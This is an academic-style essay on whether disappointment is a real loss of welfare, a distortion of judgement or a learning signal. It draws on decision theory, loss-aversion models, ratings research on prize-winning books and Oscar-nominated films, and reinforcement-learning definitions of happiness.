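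The case for counting disappointment starts from the premises that both choices seem reasonable and that reasonable choices satisfy expected utility. The two choices can both satisfy it only if getting $0 in option B is a worse outcome than getting $0 in option D. Disappointment is the obvious explanation, since B gave a 99% chance of at least a million dollars and D gave only a 10% chance of anything. On this argument, disappointment therefore makes an outcome worse.

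John Broome, who defended this kind of redescription, also asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does (quoted in Bradley and Stefánsson, *Counterfactual Desirability*, 2015). According to Faria's *Time, Hope, and Independence* (2016), Broome answers that the person who draws ball 11 actually feels the disappointment. What might have been is only the cause of the feeling, so the feeling is part of that outcome. In *The Coherence of Good* (1991), Broome extends his defence of the axioms from what people prefer to what is better for them, so the argument applies to welfare as well as choice.

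Critics object that anyone can justify any choice by redescribing its outcomes in this way. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) imagines Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. His preferences are circular, but the circle disappears if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa made the same complaint about the Allais case, objecting that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

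Broome replies that two outcomes are different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but would go mountaineering rather than stay at home, because refusing would be cowardly. Cowardice is a good reason to treat staying at home instead of mountaineering as a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome. Filipović doubts that a mere feeling can justify such a distinction. If feeling silly about refusing a mountain trip is enough, Herb's dislike of Fiat in one comparison but not in another seems to be enough too.

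This objection need not rule out counting disappointment, because there is a separate reason to think unpleasant feelings are bad. If Herb would be miserable holding Fiat shares after turning down Volkswagen, he has a reason to avoid that outcome, and his preferences no longer look absurd (though he no longer cares only about returns). But that reason is the hedonist argument again. Someone who uses the Allais choices to show that disappointment is bad has to assume that it is bad in order to redescribe the outcomes.

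Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, raise a further problem. They replace the label "with disappointment" by a simplified version of Bell's theory. In the dollar version, option B pays $1.39 million on average and D pays $0.5 million, so the person who draws ball 11 falls much further short of the average under B. The theory reproduces the usual choices but violates the sure-thing principle, because how disappointing ball 11 is depends on what balls 12–100 would have paid. Most theories of regret keep the principle but fail to reproduce the choices, because they compare what a person got with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. On ball 11, that difference is $1 million in both pairs.

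Redescribing outcomes to include disappointment also conflicts with Savage's version of expected utility theory, which assumes that for every outcome there is an option that gives it whichever ball is drawn. One such option would have to guarantee "nothing, plus disappointment at missing a near-certain million", but nobody could feel that disappointment without having had a chance of the million. Faria reports that Broome accepts the difficulty but thinks expected utility theory can be true without the assumption.

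These are serious problems for anyone who wants to save expected utility. They matter less for Ana, because someone can believe that disappointment is a real loss and give up the sure-thing principle. The bigger difficulty is that the choices have other possible explanations. People may care more about the worst that could happen than expected utility allows, whatever they would feel, or they may be making a mistake. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, report that Allais presented his lotteries to Leonard Savage in 1952. Savage, whose own axioms include the sure-thing principle, chose as most people do. He later switched from the equivalent of D to the equivalent of C and wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his first answers.

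### Expecting and wanting

For a desire theorist, if Ana wanted 8,000 readers and got 6,000, she is worse off even if the publisher never tells her.

But an expectation is not a desire. Kőszegi and Rabin's dental patient expected pain but did not want it. Disappointment normally requires both an expectation and a desire, which is a problem for the claim that Ana is worse off than Ben, because Ben would presumably also have preferred an 8 to a 6. If every preference counts as a desire, Ana and Ben have the same unfulfilled desire, and their expectations make no difference.

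In a footnote, Draper distinguishes a narrow sense of "want" in which a person wants something only if she will be dissatisfied without it. Most of us would prefer to be omnipotent, but we do not want it in this sense. Expecting an 8 may have turned Ana's preference into a want of this kind, while Ben's remained a preference. If so, the 6 frustrates her desire but not his. The narrow sense is probably the better one for a theory of welfare, since it would be odd to say that we are all badly off because we are not omnipotent. So the desire-based argument can work, but only if the expectation has changed what Ana wants.

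People can also be disappointed when they get exactly what they wanted. *Dead Sea Apple Cases of Disappointment*, named after a fruit that looks delicious but tastes foul, presents such cases as a challenge to desire theories, which seem to imply that getting the fruit improves a person's life. A desire theorist could answer that the person wanted the fruit as she imagined it and never got that. Expectations would then matter in another way, because they help determine what a person wanted. Ana asked a chatbot for an answer and got one, but if she wanted the answer she had imagined, she didn't get it.

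### When disappointment is fitting

Draper is mainly concerned with when a person has good reason to be disappointed. The philosopher Fred Feldman measures how bad an event is for someone by comparing her life with the life she would have had otherwise. In Feldman's example, his life is worth 500 if he dies in a plane crash and 1,100 if he survives, so the crash leaves him 600 worse off. Draper objects to Feldman's calling this a terrible misfortune merely because the difference is large. Someone who fails to find Aladdin's lamp has a much worse life than she would have had with three wishes, but it would be silly to be upset about it. Missing a long-awaited trip to Barcelona with friends because of unexpected jury duty is a much smaller loss, but it is reasonable to be disappointed.

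Draper bases a principle on the fact that the trip was likely, unlike the lamp. It applies when a person is highly likely to receive a large benefit, knows this and hopes for it, but an event prevents it and leaves her life much less good than it would have been. Other things being equal, the event is a misfortune for her and severe disappointment is fitting. Other things are not equal if, for example, she misses an inheritance because a rich aunt unexpectedly recovers. Calling disappointment fitting also doesn't mean that she ought to feel it, just as fear of a dangerous animal is fitting even if the animal is more likely to attack a person who is afraid.

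Draper tests the principle on lotteries. Picking the wrong numbers in a state lottery is not a misfortune, but dropping the winning ticket down a storm drain is. A finalist with a one-in-three chance of a million dollars is a harder case. Draper is somewhat inclined to say that losing would merit rather severe disappointment, even though winning was unlikely. The principle therefore gives sufficient conditions for fitting disappointment, and Draper leaves room for disappointment to be fitting in other cases.

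The same reasoning applies to Ana if she knew she had a 90% chance of an 8 and was unlucky. Two points on a ten-point scale may not be a large benefit, but mild disappointment would be fitting. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks she must be making a mistake, but it does not show that she is worse off than Ben. In Feldman's example, the passenger's chance of surviving the flight affects whether distress is fitting, but the shorter life is worth 500 either way. Similarly, Ana has had bad luck that Ben has not, and she may be right to mind, but apart from the feeling, her 6 can be worth as much as his.

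Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a rational person can let the value of what happens depend on what could have happened. If a hospital has one kidney and two equally needy patients, most people think the death of one is less bad if a fair lottery decided who got the kidney, because the patient who died had a chance. Ana could likewise care, for its own sake, about having narrowly missed an 8. But they defend this only as something people may rationally care about, so if Ana doesn't care about near misses, their argument gives no reason to think that hers has harmed her.

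### Expecting too much

Draper uses "likely" to mean objectively likely. If believing that something was likely were enough, a man who thought he could climb Everest barefoot for a million-dollar prize would suffer a misfortune when he failed. Draper thinks a person who has set her heart on finding Aladdin's lamp is unfortunate only in wanting it, hoping for it and wasting her time. So if Ana had no good reason to expect an 8, her disappointment is not fitting, and the fault is in her expectation. Her disappointment may still hurt just as much, and the hedonist argument applies to it in full.

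Counting the pain of disappointment as a loss of welfare has an awkward consequence for dividing resources. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model with η = 1 and λ = 2, suppose a planner can raise either Ana's result or Ben's from 6 to 7, when Ana expected at least 7 and Ben expected no more than 6. Helping Ana raises her utility by 3, with 1 from consumption and 2 from reducing her shortfall, since losses count double. Helping Ben raises his by 2, with 1 from consumption and 1 from exceeding his expectations. A planner who wants the highest total will therefore help Ana because she expected more than Ben. Once people realise this, they have a reason to expect more, or to say that they do.

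A hedonist can resist part of this. Ana's pain is a reason to prevent or relieve it, but not necessarily by giving her an 8. Telling her beforehand what to expect might do as much good with fewer resources. So she can be worse off because of her inflated expectation without having a claim to a better result.

Claims seem to depend on something other than expectations, because someone who expects very little can have a claim to much more. Draper mentions a woman in a society with deeply sexist norms who inevitably misses the chance to develop her talents. Resentment would be the right response, because she ought to have had that chance, but disappointment would not, since she never had any prospect of it.

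Ana's position changes if a seller told her to expect an 8, because she then has a complaint against the seller. But a sceptical customer who heard the same promise, expected a 6 and was not disappointed has one too. Ana's only additional complaint is that the exaggeration caused her disappointment, which an honest description would have prevented.

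## The view that disappointment distorts judgement

On the distortion view, Ana's disappointment is like someone's fear of a harmless spider, which is unpleasant even though she is in no danger. People who hold this view think we should judge how well Ana has done by her consumption utility and leave out the comparison with an 8 she never had. They can admit that her disappointment is unpleasant, but they deny that it measures what is at stake for her, either when she makes choices or when she gives ratings.

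### Mistakes in choosing

Kőszegi and Rabin partly support this view. In the closing paragraph of their 2006 paper, they give two reasons to doubt that people who choose as their model predicts maximise their true well-being.

Narrow bracketing means judging each decision alone instead of together with everything else that is going on. O'Donoghue and Sprenger retell a story about the economist Paul Samuelson, who offered his lunch companions a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because the loss would feel bigger than the gain, but was willing to take 100 such bets. Samuelson proved that expected utility theory rules out this pair of answers.

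Loss aversion with narrow bracketing, or judging each bet on its own, explains why someone would refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Suppose a lost dollar weighs 2.5 times as much as a gained one. A single bet is then worth half of 200 minus half of 250, or −25. Two bets considered together give a quarter chance of winning $400, a half chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200, which is worth 100 + 50 − 125 = +25. Over 100 bets, the average winnings are $5,000 and the chance of ending up behind is less than one in 2,000. Since life offers many small gambles, someone who refuses every good one for fear of disappointment will end up poorer, and gains would have offset most of the losses she avoided.

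The same arithmetic applies to results like Ana's. Suppose she asks a chatbot ten questions in a day, expects each answer to score 6, and gets five 8s and five 4s. If she judges each answer separately, with η = 1 and λ = 2 as before, each 8 adds 2 and each 4 subtracts 4, so her gain–loss utility is −10. If she judges the day as a whole, her total is the 60 points she expected, so her gain–loss utility is zero.

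The second figure is not obviously the right one. If she felt every disappointment as it came, −10 may be a fair record of her day. Narrow bracketing is a mistake about well-being only if a loss that seems large when people are choosing later feels like one event among many. That is plausible for money, because all the wins and losses go into the same account, but less plausible for ten separate answers, since a good recipe does not make up for bad advice about medication.

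The other reason is that people may underestimate how quickly they will adapt. The shopper described earlier loses 0.2 by paying 1.2 for shoes worth 1 to her, because she expects to lose 0.8 by going home without them. But suppose she would soon have forgotten both the shoes and the money she saved, so that gains and losses count for less than a quarter of what she imagines. She would then have lost less than 0.2 by going home without the shoes, so she overpaid to avoid a slight disappointment. O'Donoghue and Sprenger connect this with projection bias, the tendency to underestimate how much one's tastes will change. They add that people may also misjudge how loss-averse they are, a mistake that could go in either direction.

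Both mechanisms concern the size of the loss. A person who expects to be miserable for a week but recovers in an hour is still miserable for that hour. So the mechanisms are good reasons to give gain–loss utility less weight than people's choices suggest, but not to ignore it.

O'Donoghue and Sprenger raise a stronger doubt. Fairly innocuous changes in an experiment's procedure seem able to alter what people count as a gain or a loss. If a researcher could turn Ana's loss into a gain by mentioning that most people get a 5, it is hard to believe that she had lost much. However, a feeling can be easy to change and still be real while it lasts, like a bad mood that a joke can end.

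### Mistakes in rating

The distortion view is easier to defend for ratings of quality, which can be wrong in a way that feelings cannot. Psychologists and marketing researchers have described two ways in which expectations might distort these ratings. In a contrast effect, a person exaggerates the gap between what she expected and what she got, so a decent product looks poor to somebody who hoped for an excellent one. In an assimilation effect, she finds the clash between belief and experience uncomfortable and reduces it by judging the product to be closer to what she expected.

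*Consumer Dissatisfaction* (Anderson, 1973) considered four theories of how people evaluate a product that differs from what they expected. They may play down the gap, exaggerate it, play down small gaps and exaggerate large ones, or rate the product lower for any mismatch, even a pleasant one. Anderson found that when expectations are too far above actual performance, the evaluation may be less favourable than when the gap is somewhat smaller. The third theory fits this best. A little exaggeration in an advertisement may improve what customers think of the product, but a lot may backfire.

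The marketing researcher Richard Oliver proposed in 1980 that expectations affect satisfaction in two ways. They set a baseline, and satisfaction then rises or falls from it depending on whether the product seemed better or worse than the customer expected. Both effects could have influenced Ana's and Ben's ratings. Suppose that each point of expectation above 6 raises a rating by half a point, each point below 6 lowers it by half a point, and gains and losses count as in the model above. Ana's rating is then 6 + 1 − 4 = 3 and Ben's is 6 − 1 + 2 = 7, which are the ratings they gave. But η = 0.5 and λ = 3 produced the same ratings with no assimilation, so the ratings alone do not determine how large each effect was.

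Overall, research on customers seems to favour assimilation. A meta-analysis in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* found that consumers' satisfaction ratings move towards their expectations, although how well the product seems to perform matters most. Similarly, Morabito and colleagues found that language-model users kept a better opinion of a model that a web page had oversold.

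Assimilation, the pull of a rating towards what the person expected, helps the case for the distortion view. If ratings simply recorded how well off people were, a seller's modest exaggeration would make customers better off. It is more natural to say that they think the product is better than it is. If the upward pull on ratings is a mistake, it would be inconsistent to accept the downward pull of disappointment as a measure of welfare. The two cases are not quite parallel, because an oversold product's higher rating can be explained without any feeling, whereas a disappointed person may give a low rating to report her disappointment.

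### Prizes and nominations

Literary prizes allow researchers to look for contrast outside the laboratory, because a prize raises readers' expectations of a book without changing its text. Kovács and Sharkey (2014), in *The Paradox of Publicity*, compared ratings of 32 pairs of English-language books on the book review website Goodreads. One book in each pair had won a prize such as the Booker, and the other had been shortlisted for the same prize in the same year and lost. Mismatched Bookends (2014), a blog that reposted a newspaper report on the study, puts the number of reviews at 38,817. The winners gained readers after the announcement, but their ratings fell. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, they fell by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale over two years, while the runners-up kept their high ratings.

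The fall in a book's ratings after it wins a prize looks like contrast, and *Reading into reviews*, in University of Chicago Magazine, reports that raised expectations are one of three explanations Kovács and Sharkey offer. Another is a snob effect, in which some readers are put off by a book that everyone else is reading. The third is poor fit. A prize attracts people who would not normally choose that kind of book, and they like it less. Suppose a book's natural readers rate it 4.2 on average and the newcomers rate it 3.7. Once there are as many newcomers as natural readers, the average falls by a quarter of a point to 3.95, although no reader was disappointed or changed her mind.

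Chicago Booth Review (2014) describes how Kovács and Sharkey tested whether prizewinning books drew readers who were poorly suited to them. They used each reader's past ratings of books in the same genre to predict how she would rate the new one. Before the announcement, future winners and losers had equal predicted ratings. Afterwards, the winners' predicted ratings were lower. Because the predictions come from ratings of other books, they cannot reflect disappointment with the prizewinner, so the pool of readers must have changed. When Kovács and Sharkey allowed for readers' changing tastes and for the rise in popularity, the negative effect of winning disappeared.

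That is fairly strong evidence that inflated hopes don't explain the whole fall, but they may still have had some effect. Popularity also raises expectations, so statistically adjusting for it may remove some of the effect of disappointment along with that of snobbery. And with only 32 pairs, a small effect would be hard to detect.

Later work on films used far more ratings. Rossi and Schleef (2024), in *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment*, studied Oscar nominations from 1995 to 2019 using MovieLens, a website that recommends films based on its users' ratings. Films suit the question because, as Rossi (2021) points out in an earlier version, a film's quality is fixed and cinemas do not charge more after a nomination, so neither quality nor price can explain a change in ratings. HEC Paris' *When Oscar Nominations Make Audiences Harsher* (2026) reports that the average rating of the 427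 nominated films was 3.841 before the nominations and 3.697 afterwards. This raw fall of 0.144 stars combines the effects of changed expectations and a changed audience.

Rossi and Schleef separated the two by training a recommendation algorithm on the films that users had rated before the nominations. Users who would get much the same recommendations presumably have similar tastes. The researchers then compared similar users who rated the same film, some before it was nominated and some after. The later users gave lower ratings, by more than 7% of the gap between nominated and other films before the nominations. In Rossi's earlier data that gap was about 0.74 stars. If it was about the same here, disappointment lowered the average rating by roughly 0.05 stars, or about a third of the raw fall. Rossi's earlier method, which compared one person's ratings of a nominated film and a similar film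 without a nomination, gave an effect of more than 5% of the gap within thirty days.

The published version of *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment* also analyses users' comments on the films, which point to disappointment rather than snobbery, lack of interest or worse viewing conditions. The effect was largest among users who had rated few films. Rossi's explanation in the HEC Paris article is that people who go to the cinema once a year rely on nominations to choose what to see. Some doubt remains because people who see a film early may be especially keen on it, and an algorithm that matches users on their general tastes would not detect this.

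Even so, this is better evidence than the book study that expectations alone can lower ratings. For future viewers, the fall is a distortion, since it doesn't reflect the film itself. HEC Paris notes that ratings also feed recommendation algorithms, so the fall may make good films harder to find. But the effect is very small compared with Ana's three points. This may be partly because a nomination raises most viewers' expectations by much less than the two points in her example, but nobody measured what the viewers expected.

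### People who expect little

The argument so far has been about people who expect too much, but the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen considered people who expect too little. He argued that people who live in lasting deprivation often come to terms with it by learning to want and expect little, and may say they are content with lives that are plainly bad. He concluded that reported satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people live. As an example, he noted that people in Kerala, which had the highest life expectancy in India, reported more illness than people in Bihar, where lives were much shorter.

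Suppose that Dina's life is worth 2 on Ana's scale and that she has learned to expect only a 1. With η = 1 and λ = 2, her utility is 2 + 1 = 3. Ana, who has a 6 and expected an 8, has a utility of 2. If gain–loss utility counts in full, Dina is better off than Ana, which is very hard to believe. The distortion view argues that if Dina's pleasant surprise should not affect our judgement of how well off she is, then, by consistency, neither should Ana's disappointment affect our judgement of her.

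This view seems right as a claim about evidence. Dina's contentment and Ana's discontent are both bad guides to their circumstances. Someone who wants to know what either of them has should correct for what she expected.

This argument is weaker as a claim about welfare, because Sen counted happiness as one of the things that make a life go well, though not the only one. Dina's cheerfulness can be good for her without making up for her poverty. If we treat Ana the same way, her disappointment does not cancel the 6, but it can still be bad for her. Consistency therefore supports counting gain–loss utility at less than its full value, but not ignoring it.

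Accuracy gives no reason to treat the two cases differently. Dina may be right to expect little, and if she correctly expected 2, her utility would be 2, with no gain or loss. The model would still show that she has very little, so Sen's objection would not apply to it. The objection does apply to a survey that measures only whether she is satisfied.

A more promising difference is how each attitude would change if the person learned what others have. If Dina saw what other people had and could have it too, she would probably stop being content with a 2, and this is much of the reason for distrusting her contentment now. Whether Ana's disappointment would last depends on the facts. If she learned that nobody ever gets an 8, it might well disappear, and it would be fair to call it a distortion. But if she learned that most people get an 8 and that she was unlucky, it would remain and perhaps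 grow. So the comparison with Dina supports the distortion view only for disappointments that rest on unfounded hopes.

The Indian health reports are more like mistaken ratings than feelings. Someone who has never seen a doctor may be ill without knowing it, so she can be wrong about her health.

### Removing the bias from choices

If loss aversion is an error, an economist should be able to estimate it and correct for it. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a way to do this for health services deciding which treatments to fund. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, explains the problem they faced. Researchers can ask a person what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as living with a given illness for certain. Or they can specify the chance and ask which state of health, if certain, would be as good. The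 two answers should match, but they usually don't, and people seem more cautious when they answer the first question.

The proposed explanation is that the first question makes the certain state the reference point, so death looks like a loss and people will risk it only for a very good chance of full health. To correct for this, the economist first fits a version of prospect theory, the leading descriptive theory of risky choice, to a person's answers. This gives estimates of how much she values each outcome, how loss-averse she is and how far she distorts probabilities. The economist then keeps the values, sets the loss-aversion parameter λ to 1 so that losses and gains count equally, replaces the distorted probabilities with the true ones and calculates expected utility. In an experiment, the correction greatly reduced the mismatch between the two kinds of answer.

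Loss aversion makes the even gamble between an 8 and a 4 worth 5 to Ana, so she would rather have a sure 5.5. The procedure sets λ to 1, which makes the gamble worth 6, so an adviser who follows the corrected figure will choose it for her. The adviser can claim to be helping her get what she values and correcting only her way of getting it, which philosophers call means paternalism.

Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, argues that the claim fails even if expected utility is the right theory of rational choice and prospect theory describes people accurately, mainly because choices do not show what λ stands for. Two people can make the same choices, one because talk of losses leads her to give them more weight than her own values warrant, and the other because she really does care more about losses than gains. The correction may help the first person, but it overrides something the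 second values. Bleichrodt and his co-authors had limited their correction to cases in which the line between gain and loss depends only on wording. If a person had intrinsic reasons to mind losses, they counted this as part of her genuine utility.

Thoma mentions studies in which the values that remain after the correction agreed with people's direct judgements of how strongly they preferred one outcome to another when no risk was involved. This is encouraging independent evidence for the method, but one of the two studies Thoma names used only gambles in which every outcome was a gain, so it provides no evidence about shortfalls.

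Thoma's other objection would hold even if the economist had measured people's values perfectly. Suppose the Cookie Monster values every cookie equally and prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 100 or none. His cousin values cookies the same way but prefers the gamble, which gives 50 on average. Neither seems irrational. The correction would remove the Cookie Monster's caution and choose the gamble for him, as though he had tried and failed to maximise his average. Thoma thinks it would be more respectful to use whichever expected-utility model fits his choices most closely. The same approach would leave Ana with her sure 5.5, because a model in which 5 lies halfway in utility between 4 and 8 fits her valuation of the gamble perfectly.

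Thoma's arguments are about choice under risk, and they don't show that disappointment is a real loss. They do show that an economist can't conclude the opposite simply by treating every departure from expected utility theory as a bias and measuring people's welfare with those departures removed.

Sugden's criticism is more sweeping. Sugden argues that a preference is either a mental state or a regularity in someone's choices, and that neither can be true or false, so there is nothing for a "bias" to deviate from. Suppose you win a competition and can take either €100 or an even chance of €250. If you think of both prizes as gains, you will take the gamble. If you feel that you already have the €100 and would be risking it to win another €150, and losses weigh twice as much as gains, you will refuse. Sugden compares these two ways of thinking to the picture that can be seen as a vase or as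 two faces, and holds that neither is the correct one. Expected utility theory doesn't settle the matter either, because its axioms only specify which preferences are consistent with one another.

Sugden still allows λ to be set to 1. A health service has to make decisions, and citizens can reasonably expect it to make them consistently. It may therefore adjust people's preferences until they fit the theory it uses, which Sugden calls regularisation. But it should present the result as its own judgement, not as a discovery about what people truly want. On this account, someone who ignores Ana's disappointment has made a decision about what to count, and should say so.

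That seems right for preferences, but Sugden also accepts that beliefs about matters of fact can be mistaken. If Ana was certain of getting an 8, her expectation was a false belief. If she then says that an accurate answer is full of errors, her rating is false too. So the distortion view can still apply when a person is judging something that has a right answer, because contrast and assimilation can then be errors in the ordinary sense.

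Ana's feeling of disappointment is harder to call an error. A defender of the distortion view could say that welfare is how people actually feel over time, and that choices driven by loss aversion are mistakes whenever they rest on exaggerated predictions of those feelings. This defines "mistake" clearly, but it also makes any disappointment Ana feels part of her welfare. To exclude it, the defender needs a theory on which her welfare depends only on what she got, and evidence about biased choices and ratings cannot establish such a theory.

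## The view that disappointment is a learning signal

On a third view, disappointment exists to correct beliefs. It moves Ana's expectation from 8 towards the 6 she got, but it is a poor guide to how well her life is going.

The simplest learning rule adds a fixed fraction of the prediction error to the old expectation. Suppose the fraction is one half and Ana keeps getting 6s. Her expectation falls from 8 to 7, then 6.5, then 6.25, and her prediction errors shrink from −2 to −1 to −0.5. Soon she is hardly disappointed, although her results have not improved.

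Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) argue in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* that moods help people learn in a similar way. On their account, mood depends on whether recent outcomes were better or worse than expected, and it affects how a person perceives the next one. Their example is an animal looking for fruit. After several disappointing trees its mood is low, so it perceives the next fruit as worse than it is and quickly lowers its expectations for all the trees. If winter is coming, this distortion is useful because it speeds up learning.

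Eldar and colleagues also describe what happens to someone who learns less from bad surprises than from good ones. Suppose Ana's results are 8 and 4 equally often, and she moves her expectation 20% of the way toward a result that is better than expected but only 10% of the way toward one that is worse. Her expectation will settle around 6.7, above the average result of 6, so on average she will keep being disappointed. Eldar and colleagues suggest that something like this may contribute to depression. In such a case, lasting disappointment is evidence of a problem with learning, even if the results are decent.

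But pain is useful too, because it warns people of injury, and nobody concludes from this that pain doesn't matter. A defender of this view has to say what Ana's welfare consists of to justify leaving disappointment out of it.

### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose treating the prediction error itself as happiness. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program, for example) takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. It keeps an estimate V of the total reward it can expect from its present situation, in which later rewards count for less. They define its happiness at each step as

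r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward it has just received and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later step counts. If Ana's result is the end of the matter, nothing follows it and her happiness is 6 + 0 − 8 = −2. They leave aside whether any program is conscious of this.

They don't simply equate happiness with reward, because adding one point to every reward would leave the agent's problem essentially unchanged. The same actions would still be best, and they think the agent's happiness should not change much either. This argument is more convincing for programs than for people. If every moment of Ana's life became a little more pleasant, her choices might stay the same, but she would surely be better off.

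The definition has two parts. *Payout* is the reward minus the reward the agent expected, and *good news* is the change in what it expects from the future. In one example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane just before the crew announce that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the bad news outweighs it, so she is unhappy overall.

The gap between an outcome and what someone expected can come from luck, from a mistaken expectation, or from both. Suppose someone expects a fair die to average 2.5, when it averages 3.5, and she rolls a 6. She beats her expectation by 3.5, of which 2.5 is luck and 1 is pessimism. Similarly, if Ana was certain of an 8 but actually had a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 6, the true average was 7.8. Of her 2-point shortfall, 1.8 points were bad luck and only 0.2 came from expecting too much. She can therefore learn little from a single disappointment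 about whether her beliefs were wrong.

### Why an informed agent scores zero

Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. For such an agent, V(now) is by definition the average of r + γV(next), so the difference between r + γV(next) and V(now) averages zero. The agent can still have good or bad luck, but the two cancel out on average.

If γ is 0.5 and an agent receives a reward of 10 at every step, forever, the value of its situation is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20. Its happiness at each step is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. An agent that receives −10 at every step, and knows it, also has a happiness of −10 − 10 + 20 = 0.

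If this quantity were all of welfare, a well-informed person in constant pain would be as well off as a well-informed person with a wonderful life. Curing the pain would help her only until she got used to being well. Kőszegi and Rabin's model avoids this conclusion because it also counts consumption utility. Daswani and Leike avoid it too, in a way, by identifying reward with pleasure and distinguishing pleasure from happiness. But they also hope that a theory of happiness could guide the ethical treatment of algorithms, and for that their definition of happiness would leave out most of what matters.

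They have a related result that an agent's expected happiness is zero or below if it knows how much reward the best course of action would bring but follows another. Someone who always compares her life with the best one open to her can expect to be disappointed, even if her predictions about that better life are correct.

An agent could keep its happiness positive at every step by fixing its estimates below the worst possible future, but Daswani and Leike point out that it would not act sensibly. They also give an example in which pessimism doesn't bring happiness. An agent can stay where it is and get a reward of 0 at every step, or take a reward of −1 to move to a place where it can get 2 at every step. A slightly pessimistic agent never moves, and its happiness stays at zero. A slightly optimistic agent moves. Its happiness is about −1 for one step and then about 2, which fades as it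 learns what the new place is worth.

How quickly the happiness fades depends on how fast the learner adapts. At the learning rate of 0.1 that they use, each step in the new place brings 5% less happiness than the one before, and the total approaches 40. At half that learning rate, the total would approach 80. The slower learner gets the same rewards, and its total is twice as high only because it takes longer to get used to them. That makes sense for a measure of surprise but is strange for a measure of how well a life goes.

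### The cookie

Daswani and Leike cite Brian Tomasik's work on the moral status of simple learning programs. Tomasik asks whether you would rather be unexpectedly told that you will get a cookie in a few minutes, or be eating a cookie you have known about for a few minutes. He thinks the eating has more moral relevance.

Under Daswani and Leike's definition, all the happiness from a cookie comes from being told it is coming. If the cookie is worth 10, arrives at the next step and γ is 0.9, the announcement brings 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 and eating the cookie brings 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. They can reply that they never denied that eating it gives pleasure. Tomasik accepts that their definition captures being pleased with one's situation in a high-level sense. They disagree about whether this or the pleasure of eating matters more, and Tomasik's answer, the pleasure, seems right for cookies.

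The example's implications for disappointment are less clear. If raw pleasure and pain are what matter, the 6 Ana gets matters more than the news that it isn't an 8. But the news can also hurt, and a standard based on raw feeling has to count that hurt. The example shows that prediction errors are not all of welfare, but it doesn't settle whether the feelings that accompany them are part of it.

Tomasik also draws on the classic findings about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, which Zhu (2026) summarises in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*. An unexpected reward produces a burst of activity in dopamine neurons. Once an animal has learned that a cue comes before the reward, the burst occurs at the cue, and activity dips below its usual level if the reward then fails to arrive. This pattern closely matches r + γV(next) − V(now). Tomasik concludes that pleasure goes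 with the reward and not with the dopamine, since people mainly enjoy food when they eat it.

Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, explores a different possibility, based on the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. If prediction errors play the role in a program that dopamine plays in people, and if the program feels anything at all, then a positive error might feel like what people feel when their dopamine rises. Thomas treats this as a working assumption. Even if it is correct, we would still need to know what people feel when their dopamine rises, and many neuroscientists distinguish wanting something from liking it.

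Zhu argues that no measurement of the brain could decide whether disappointment is a real loss of welfare. A measurement can show which quantity a brain computes, but it takes a further argument to show that this quantity makes a person better or worse off. Zhu applies the same reasoning to reward signals inside AI systems. This reasoning also limits the learning-signal view, because finding that disappointment works like a prediction error would not show that it is irrelevant to welfare.

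### When disappointment helps a learner

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to test whether a learner gains anything from being hard to please. Their programs searched for food on a grid with walls, where finding food earned 1 point and stepping on poison cost 1. The reward each program learned from could combine three parts:

- the points themselves
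- the points minus what the program had come to expect from that action, which is a form of habituation
- the points minus a fixed aspiration level

They tried 1,330 combinations of weights and judged each only by the points it collected. The table gives the average total for the best program of each type on a seven-by-seven grid.

| Setting | Points only | Habituation only | Aspiration only | Habituation and aspiration |
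|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the program can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Program moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Aspirations helped because they made programs explore. With an aspiration of 0.95, an empty square brings −0.95, so the program prefers squares it has not tried. A program that learns only from points wanders until it happens to find the food. Habituation helped mainly when the food moved. A program that learns only from points comes to value the food square so highly that it stays there long after the food has gone. Programs that compare points with an expectation or an aspiration value the square much less, so they leave after a few disappointments.

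High aspirations hurt performance when rewards were rare. On a larger grid, programs with aspirations alone averaged 103 points, while programs that also had habituation averaged 130. In a simplified version of this grid, the program was returned to the start after every meal. Repeated disappointment had made the starting area seem so bad that the program began to avoid the food, because eating sent it back there. Comparing rewards with an aspiration level also didn't help when ten options were almost equally good. Programs that did so scored about the same as programs that didn't (4,786 and 4,792) but were constantly dissatisfied.

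Aspirations that are too low cause a different problem. With an aspiration of −0.1, an empty square gives a subjective reward of +0.1, so the program can keep collecting reward on empty squares and will probably never find the food. In another test, where the value of the options kept drifting, the most successful program raised its aspiration at every step. It earned 34,609 points, compared with 32,220 for a program that learned only from points, while its subjective reward kept falling.

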